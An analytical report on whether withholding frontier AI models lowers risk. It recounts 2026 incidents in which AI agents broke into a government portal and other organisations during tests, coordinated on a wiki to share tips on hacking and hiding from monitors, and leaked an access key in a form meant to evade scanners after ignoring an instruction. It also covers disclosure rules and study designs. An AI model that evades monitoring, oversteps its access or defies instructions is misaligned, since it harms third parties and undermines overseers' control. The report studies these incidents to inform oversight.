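OpenAI had told the agents in that test to hack something, but a month earlier, one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal while researching medical spending. The portal provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and had blocked the agent's access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that the agent wrote files onto an internal server, and that OpenAI says the episode took place during an internal evaluation.

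The delay in disclosing the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails that a minister released to parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister told the public in late September.

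In another case, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming, as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to continue on a backup page. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 17,000, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers discovered the activity and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

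OpenAI then set up a voluntary system for reporting such behaviour. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six reports. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, an article in Romanian, describes two cases from the collection, which had grown to nine.

In the first, from 27 May, a researcher was using an internal model to write a mathematical proof and told it not to draw on another team's work. The model agreed but later tried again to do so, and it put an access key into a public code repository in a form meant to get past automated scanners. The researcher noticed before the monitoring system raised an alarm, and OpenAI disabled the keys. This is the clearest case of misconduct during ordinary internal use rather than training or testing.

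The second is the episode of 20 September that led to OpenAI's pause, in which an agent in training got a query through to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within about 15 minutes, a researcher was looking into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. In July, agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI investigated. The faster response in September suggests that developers can reduce this risk considerably without changing what they release, though a single response doesn't prove that OpenAI now catches every case.

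OpenAI's review also found activity on US government websites during training and evaluation. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes three cases. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents read public information in ways that OpenAI had not expected. Agents also used credentials left online to get public data from the Census Bureau. In the third case, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. None of these is a known compromise of a sensitive system, and grouping them with the attack on Hugging Face would overstate the harm on record.

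### Other developers' tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Opus 4.7 was already public, but withholding it would not have prevented the breach unless Anthropic had also stopped testing it, because the breach happened in Anthropic's own test.

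There is less evidence about Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a news story about OpenAI on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, mentions in passing that a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. This is weak evidence, though the description closely resembles what Anthropic reported about its own models.

The UK's AISI, an outside evaluator, had the same trouble, counting 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. OpenAI, whose models were involved in the incidents, says AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could fetch their own tools as a real attacker would, and had turned off the filters against hacking. The agents therefore took the unsanctioned actions with access they already had, without needing to escape.

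The table classifies the cases for which the stage and the dates are reasonably clear.

| Incident | Stage | Was the model public? | Who was affected | Time until the public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May | Training | No | Mainly OpenAI | About three months |
| OpenAI model exposes an access key, May | Internal use | No | OpenAI | At least 16 weeks |
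| Medicare portal, June | Evaluation | No; an internal agent with fewer safeguards | An Australian government agency | About 14 weeks |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Mostly no; GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part | Hugging Face, some of its users, users of two other services, and OpenAI | 8 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Evaluation | One of the three was | Three organisations | Up to about three months |
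| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot, September | Training | No | No known victim | Within a week |

Most of the known victims had no connection with the test that harmed them. Hugging Face's security team saw an intruder and could respond at once, but the Australian agency didn't know it had been a victim until OpenAI emailed it.

### Why the incidents cannot settle where most risk lies

These incidents confirm METR's January 2025 argument that a model can do harm before its release. *s* is therefore below 1 for harm that AI agents do on their own initiative, but the incidents are consistent with both 0.9 and 0.1.

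To narrow this down, someone would have to count how much companies and the public each use AI agents, and how often each kind of use leads to harm of similar severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run a million agents internally and ten of them break into other people's computers, while customers run a billion agents and a hundred of them do the same. An internal agent is then 100 times as likely to cause a break-in, but customers' agents cause ten times as many break-ins in total. Comparing the rates would help a company decide where to spend money on monitoring. Estimating how much harm withholding could prevent requires comparing the totals, but there is no common measure of internal and public use from which to calculate that comparison.

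The closest available figures don't help much. AISI's ten runs out of 122 are about 8%, but the sample is so small that the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The runs were also simulated cyberattacks with the filters off, and few customers use an agent that way. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. Agents that found the message board drew others in, so these were not 700 independent failures. If the first few had not managed to communicate, there might have been no attack.

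Uneven detection also distorts the record. OpenAI can search billions of its own training and evaluation runs, including the agents' written reasoning, but nobody can search the runs of people who use an open-weight model on their own machines, so internal incidents look relatively more common than they are. But a company can also keep quiet about what it finds, and the public learned of the wiki only because outsiders came across the pages. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents with much deeper access. The Decoder reports that investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar things had happened. Such searches across companies could supply the internal half of the missing comparison.

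The internal record also looks worse because OpenAI's tests differed from ordinary use. According to its technical report, the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The same model may therefore be more dangerous in its developer's test environment than when customers use it. Some of that danger comes from preparing for release, since OpenAI runs ExploitGym partly to decide what protection a public version needs. A company that never planned to release anything could skip some of these tests, but it would then know less about the models its own staff were using. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved in the July attack, but it tested the model anyway.

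The harm so far has also been modest. The victims had to replace passwords, rebuild systems and investigate, which is expensive, but there are no reports of deaths or stolen patient records. OpenAI could still stop its agents once it noticed them, so these cases are a mild form of loss of control. They are poor evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, before or after release. They do support the view that capable agents will ignore boundaries, and the claim that companies can fail to notice for weeks. But they give no reason yet to revise the view that most of the danger comes from criminals using public models.

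### How much of the research the models do

A model can also affect total risk from inside a company by speeding up the development of the next model, even when it behaves exactly as its users want. Anthropic publishes a rating of the share of its AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Leading research demands much more of a model than writing code does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. If both figures are about right, people led almost all projects in early 2026, while Claude wrote most of the code.

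Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. This could be true even though Claude leads about a quarter of the work. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude completes that share instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to complete half the work instantly. In practice, Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, but its own projects take time and may need correction, which would lower it. Research also has to wait for chips to run experiments, however quickly people design the experiments.

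Both findings come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings and has incentives that could bias the results in either direction. A high share impresses investors and supports the company's warnings about the pace of AI. But a finding of rapid acceleration could bring extra obligations under its own safety policy, which gives it a reason to set a strict standard for "sustained" or "twofold". An outside auditor could check the first number fairly easily by rating a random sample of the same projects. The second is harder to check because that requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without Claude.

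OpenAI has similar ambitions. Kwon and Casper quote its goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In September, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Withholding a model doesn't slow this research at the company that built it. OpenAI, for example, kept using the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra to do research after shelving Astra's public release. Withholding a model might even speed up the company's research by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers. But it would also keep rivals from using the model in their own research, so research across the industry could speed up or slow down. The two-step argument about takeover depends on a model that does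 research with little human direction, so it deserves more weight as a model leads more of the research. Claude doesn't yet fit that description, since it leads 26% of the research and works under supervision.

### Would companies keep such models to themselves?

The gap between companies' internal models and public ones would widen if companies stopped selling the models that are best at research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly from frontier AI companies and universities, and asked whether they expected this. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, 4 expected public deployment, and 6 gave mixed answers, some because they thought companies would differ.

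The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to give its competitors a tool for catching up. Researchers mentioned the shortage of chips in ten interviews. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1,000,000, in which case a company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out. Researchers mentioned the danger that others would copy or misuse the model in six interviews.

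Those who expected public release mostly cited financial pressure, which came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and investors want to see growing revenue. In seven interviews, researchers thought a government might stop a company from keeping such a system to itself. Companies might also keep the best model private and sell a steady supply of new, weaker models distilled from it.

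Most of these motives have little to do with safety. A company that withholds a model to protect its lead has no particular reason to secure the weights better, warn defenders or slow its research, but to outsiders its decision looks the same as one made out of caution.

The numbers are a rough guide to opinion among people who think about this subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, some of whom they had chosen because they had written about AI that improves itself. Claude, an AI system, sorted the interviews into the three groups. The question also covered any model able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development, which is an easy standard to meet in 2026. Companies have since continued to sell models that meet it, including Anthropic's Fable, so the prediction has not come true in its broad form. It could still come true for systems that do most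 of the research by themselves, since keeping those in-house would give a company a much larger commercial advantage.

### What the law requires before release

Until recently, a developer could decide whether to tell anyone about a model it used only internally. Kwon and Casper compared how the main American and European rules treated such models as of January 2026. The rules have begun to cover internal use, but they require less detail about it than about a public product.

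Some duties in California's SB 53 apply before a model is released. Every quarter, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It must also review its safety framework each year and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. A company must publish a risk assessment of a particular model only when it is about to release that model. Some duties apply only if a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define that word and that nobody independently checks the summaries.

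New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires quarterly summaries of internal use and leaves the same term undefined. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register. The state will therefore know which companies to ask, but registration won't reveal what models they have inside. The law lacks California's protection for employees who speak up.

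The European Union's AI Act can apply once a company puts a system into service for its own use, but it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses a model to do AI research might claim this exemption, although Kwon and Casper read it as narrow. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep a general safety framework and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They must give the authorities a detailed report on a specific model only when they place it on the market.

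Incident reporting is the duty most relevant to the cases of 2026. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency about a breach it had already recorded, which is longer than either American deadline. Whether the breach would count depends on how each American law defines an incident, and the reports go to the state rather than to the victim. Quarterly summaries would be too slow to help, because only about two months passed between the agents' first message to one another, on 12 May, and the end of the attack on Hugging Face, so all of it could have fallen between two summaries.

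In September 2026 US senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI about its agents and argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits. He offered his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as a way to require them (Blumenthal, 2026). As Kwon and Casper read the bill, though, regulators could enforce it only after a company released a system to outsiders, so they could not have used it against the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

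## Observations that would tell the views apart

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one of the three views, partly because nobody wrote down beforehand what each would predict. Each view's predictions follow from the arguments for it.

| What researchers would observe | If withholding lowers risk | If withholding changes little | If withholding raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse after a release | It rises clearly and stays higher | It hardly changes, because attackers already had substitutes | It may rise at first, then falls as defenders use the model too |
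| Harm before release | It is small compared with later harm by the public | It is large, whatever the company plans to release | It is large, and grows while outsiders cannot examine the model |
| Time attackers need to find a substitute | Longer than defenders need to repair their systems | Weeks or a few months | Shorter than most defenders need to find one |
| Public and government response as the internal-public gap grows | Officials prepare, using briefings and published test results | Preparation depends mostly on other things | Preparation comes late, after a sudden release or a serious incident |

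Not every supporter of a view would accept all its predictions. Someone who thinks withholding changes little because the danger starts inside companies can expect plenty of misuse after a release and still consider it a small part of the overall risk. Some results also fit two views. If misuse rises in the month after a release, withholding may have been lowering risk, but wide access might still improve defences over the next two years. Researchers therefore need to state the period and effect size they are looking for before they see the results.

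### Counting misuse before and after a release

The simplest study counts reports of misuse over the same number of months before and after a release. It needs records from victims, the developer and its competitors, because attackers can switch between models. The same comparison also works when a developer withdraws a model.

Suppose a developer withdraws a model, and researchers want to know whether misuse reports fall by 20% between two equal periods. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none, and they want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real fall of that size. If reports arrive independently, the count in each period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With N reports expected in the baseline period and 0.8N in the next, the expected difference is 0.2N and its standard deviation is √(1.8N). The 5% level requires a difference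 of 1.96 standard deviations, and 80% power adds another 0.84, for a total of 2.8:

**0.2N = 2.8 × √(1.8N), so N = 2.8² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 353**

The researchers therefore need about 350 reports in the baseline period. With only 20, a real 20% fall would average four reports, with a standard deviation of six. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large nearly three times in ten, and the study would detect the real fall only about one time in ten.

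Detecting a 50% fall in misuse takes about 50 baseline reports, a 10% fall about 1,500 and a 2% fall about 39,000. Withholding one of several similar models could easily change total misuse by only 2%. Finding no change therefore doesn't support the view that withholding does little unless the study had enough reports to detect a change that mattered.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in one year, or about 416 every six months, which is just enough to detect a 20% change. But one gang may open dozens of accounts, so the bans are not independent. If this clustering doubles the variance, detecting the same change would take about 700 reports instead of 350.

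Collecting more reports does not correct a biased count, such as one that rises because the developer has improved its detection. Counts of software flaws have a similar problem. Epoch AI found that serious flaws catalogued for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, a jump that coincided with the announcement of Mythos Preview. In a later analysis, Epoch AI (2026) considered it almost certain that easier discovery explained some of the increase, but noted that more people may also have started looking. By then, revisions to the records had raised the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview from roughly 440 to roughly 490. That increase of about 11% is more than half the 20% effect in the calculation.

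### The suspension of Fable 5

Developers choose when to release a model and often change other things at the same time, which weakens studies of releases. A sudden loss of access avoids this problem. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in June 2026 because of a government order that took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals and the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. If Fable 5 was helping attackers substantially, misuse should have fallen on 12 June and risen again after 1 July.

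The main flaw is the short baseline, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension. At the rate of Anthropic's earlier bans, an 18-day period would contain about 41 cases, enough to detect only a fall of more than half. The model also came back with a new filter, which blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed the government, but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. A comparison of July with June would therefore mix the effects of access and the filter. Partners also lost Mythos 5, so defenders lost a tool at the same time as attackers.

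Substitutes remained on sale throughout. The government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Since so many models can do this task, it would be unsurprising if misuse did not change, and that result would be little evidence about the stronger abilities that Fable 5's filters block.

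Anthropic could have learned more by following individual accounts, for example by checking whether those that made suspicious requests to Fable 5 on 10 June sent the same requests to Claude Opus 4.8 on 13 June or stopped. This would directly measure how many misusers switched to another Anthropic model, although Anthropic could not see those who moved to another company. Anthropic requires Fable customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can study ways round the safeguards. Unless it kept some records longer, data from launch day would have expired around 9 July, so it had to plan such a study almost as soon as the model returned.

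### Opening a model country by country

If a company opens a model to some countries before others, researchers can use a difference-in-differences design. They measure how misuse changes in a country that gains access, then subtract the change over the same dates in similar countries still without access. This removes the effect of anything that changes misuse equally in all the countries, such as a new hacking technique.

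Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 is a precedent for the method, though studies of it measured work and business rather than misuse. The Italian data protection authority acted over privacy, so the timing was unrelated to programmers' output. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days after the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier. Experienced Italian programmers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been slowing novices down.

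Their first paper on the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used a smaller sample and found that output fell by about half over the first two working days. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an 8.7% fall in productivity in the first week. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes another study, which examined the relative stock market valuations of Italian companies. Results for the same short ban thus differed greatly depending on whom researchers studied and what they measured. Researchers studying misuse would face the same choices and should publish them before seeing the data.

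Many Italians also evaded the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose on the first working day. *Beyond Code* used only the first week of data because people who evade a ban reduce its measured effect. Criminals probably have more practice at hiding their location than programmers do, and their victims may live in another country. The design would therefore work best for crimes tied to one place, such as scams in a language rarely spoken elsewhere.

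During the ban, Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. The ban is therefore a good model for studying a decision to withhold, though a poor test of what AI as a whole contributes. It lets researchers measure what people lose when one model disappears but its substitutes remain, which they need to know to estimate *c*, the fraction of release-dependent risk that withholding removes. A developer could improve on the Italian case by releasing a model to countries in random order.

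### Whether defenders used their window

A defender-first window succeeds when defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them. To measure this, researchers need to know when defenders found each flaw, when they told the software's maintainers, when a patch came out, when most users had installed it, and when anyone first exploited the flaw. The public figures for Project Glasswing include only some of these dates, and the share of flaws repaired depends heavily on what one counts.

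Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that they had patched. It also keeps a public ledger of everything its models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in that ledger on the same date, and Poireault (2026) reported the figure of 217 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

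| Flaws counted | Number | Marked as fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings in the ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Findings made public in the ledger | 7,349 | 217 | 3.0% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% |

The lowest share is small mainly because most of the findings have not reached anyone who could fix them. The highest share is a better guide to how quickly maintainers respond, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once a patch has appeared after the report, whether or not users have installed it. The listed repairs also cannot all be credited to the window, because VulnCheck found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report, including one for the encryption software OpenSSL that the startup AISLE had supplied.

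In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to check its claims. Some of that secrecy is temporary. Anthropic notes that by industry convention, researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Outsiders can therefore check old findings much better than new ones, and should judge a window some months after it closes.

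VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knows of attacks on two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have found or wanted them anyway. To tell which, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones in the same programs that people found without the restricted model.

The ledger also gives some evidence of how soon others find the same flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, attackers could probably find them too. But Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some of the rise may reflect the timing of updates.

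### Incidents per hour of agent work

Nobody could tell from the incidents of 2026 where most risk lies, because nobody knew how much work the agents had done in total. Developers could record the hours their agents worked and count unauthorised actions under a fixed definition, first in internal use and then among customers after release. Multiplying the hourly rate of unauthorised actions in each setting by the hours worked there gives the total for that setting. The customers' share of the combined total estimates *s*, the share of risk that depends on release, for this kind of harm.

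The main flaw is that the two settings differ in more than who uses the model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change code or start training runs. A lower rate among customers might therefore come from better filters, easier tasks or fewer permissions. Running the same sample of tasks in both settings would help separate these causes. Researchers would also have to count linked failures, such as those in the attack on Hugging Face, as one incident.

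A model could cause no incidents in internal use and still cause many after release. If agents run for a million hours without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million hours, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion hours of public use would produce about 3,000 incidents.

### How long each kind of actor waits

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long attackers and defenders take to replace a withheld model, how much harm opportunists would do with an easily available one, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights and the first effective use by each kind of actor. Kimi K3 was announced and made available through hosted access on the same day, and its weights were published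 11 days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital may never be able to use it effectively on its own machines.

A survey that counted only those who had already found a substitute would make the average wait look too short. Suppose researchers follow ten hospitals for a year. Four find a substitute, after 3, 5, 8 and 10 months, an average of 6.5 months. The other six are still looking when the study ends, so the ten hospitals have spent 98 months searching in total. If the chance of success is the same every month, the estimated average wait is 98 ÷ 4, or 24.5 months.

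Attackers don't answer surveys, so researchers would need other evidence of when they matched the withheld model. Seized computers and posts on criminal forums could provide some dates, but mostly for people whom the police caught or who talked about their work. Researchers could also give testers a gang's likely budget and time how long they take to match the withheld model using what is on the market. The testers could not legally use stolen weights or accounts, so they would probably take longer than a real gang.

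### Catastrophes and their precursors

None of these methods can directly measure a change in the risk of a rare catastrophe. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's yearly estimates for a human-caused epidemic are 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists. At the higher rate, researchers would have to wait roughly 1,000 years to see the 15 or so epidemics needed to confirm a difference that large. Ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower rate, since the chance of that is 97% at that rate and 86% at the higher one. Counting events cannot measure the risk of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it.

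Researchers can study precursors, which are more common events that might lead to a catastrophe or share its causes. For an engineered epidemic, these include novices' success in laboratory trials and suspicious orders for synthetic DNA. For loss of control, researchers could count attempts by agents to evade monitoring, copy their own weights or sabotage research. For a very damaging cyberattack, they could measure the time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. Concentration of power has less obvious precursors, but researchers could track how many people control the best model and how far developers' internal models are ahead of public ones.

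A precursor can change while the danger stays the same. DNA companies that improve their screening will find more suspicious orders even if no more people are trying to make a pathogen. If a developer trains its agents not to break rules during tests, recorded misconduct will fall, but the agents may only have learned to recognise tests. The people behind common incidents may also differ from those who could cause a catastrophe, so a drop in petty fraud using AI would be weak evidence about the risk from a capable terrorist.

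Models that did well on written biology tests gave novices in the laboratory trial little measurable benefit, so test scores may not reliably predict how much a model helps in practice. A precursor is more useful to measure when researchers have checked that changes in it predict changes in the next step towards harm. Researchers can check this for the early steps of making a pathogen, but they cannot ethically test the last ones.

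### What companies would have to disclose

Studies of harm before release, and of the gap between internal and public models, depend on information that only the developers have. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of disclosures for any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or safety testing, even if the public can use it too.

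| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Use | The tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; the share of changes to training systems that experts review | Rivals learn how the company works, and critics may object to weak oversight |
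| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Poor practices become public, so the company may stop looking for them |

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. They think confidentiality can address most objections. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details through secure channels. A company could also delay publishing how its internal models relate to its public ones, so that rivals don't learn of a new training run too early.

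The security objection to disclosure is strongest for details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Learning about these weaknesses helps Anthropic, but publishing them before they are fixed would also help a thief or a misaligned agent. Even a report to a regulator creates another copy that someone could steal. Announcing that a powerful internal model exists also removes the modest protection that secrecy gives against theft.

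Confidential reports are hard to verify, so a company can understate a risk in them. Charnock and colleagues point to an encouraging precedent, a single assessment in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues' list would need some additions before it could test the three views. It includes the proportion of a company's internal computing that goes to these models, but calculating an incident rate requires the total amount of agent work. They considered asking how many internal deployments were running and for how long, but gave those questions lower priority. Researchers would also need a count of every incident under the same definition, and the date when each model first entered internal use. An independent body could collect this information confidentially and publish only the rates, which would reveal little about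 how any company's monitoring works.

Regular figures on the gap between internal and public models would also let researchers check whether governments prepare later when the gap is wide. But there are few governments to compare, and a serious incident might prompt action whatever the gap. A survey experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers would show the scores of internal models to a random half of a group of officials and only public scores to the rest, then compare what the two halves say they would do. However, officials can support an expensive precaution in a survey without having to pay for it.
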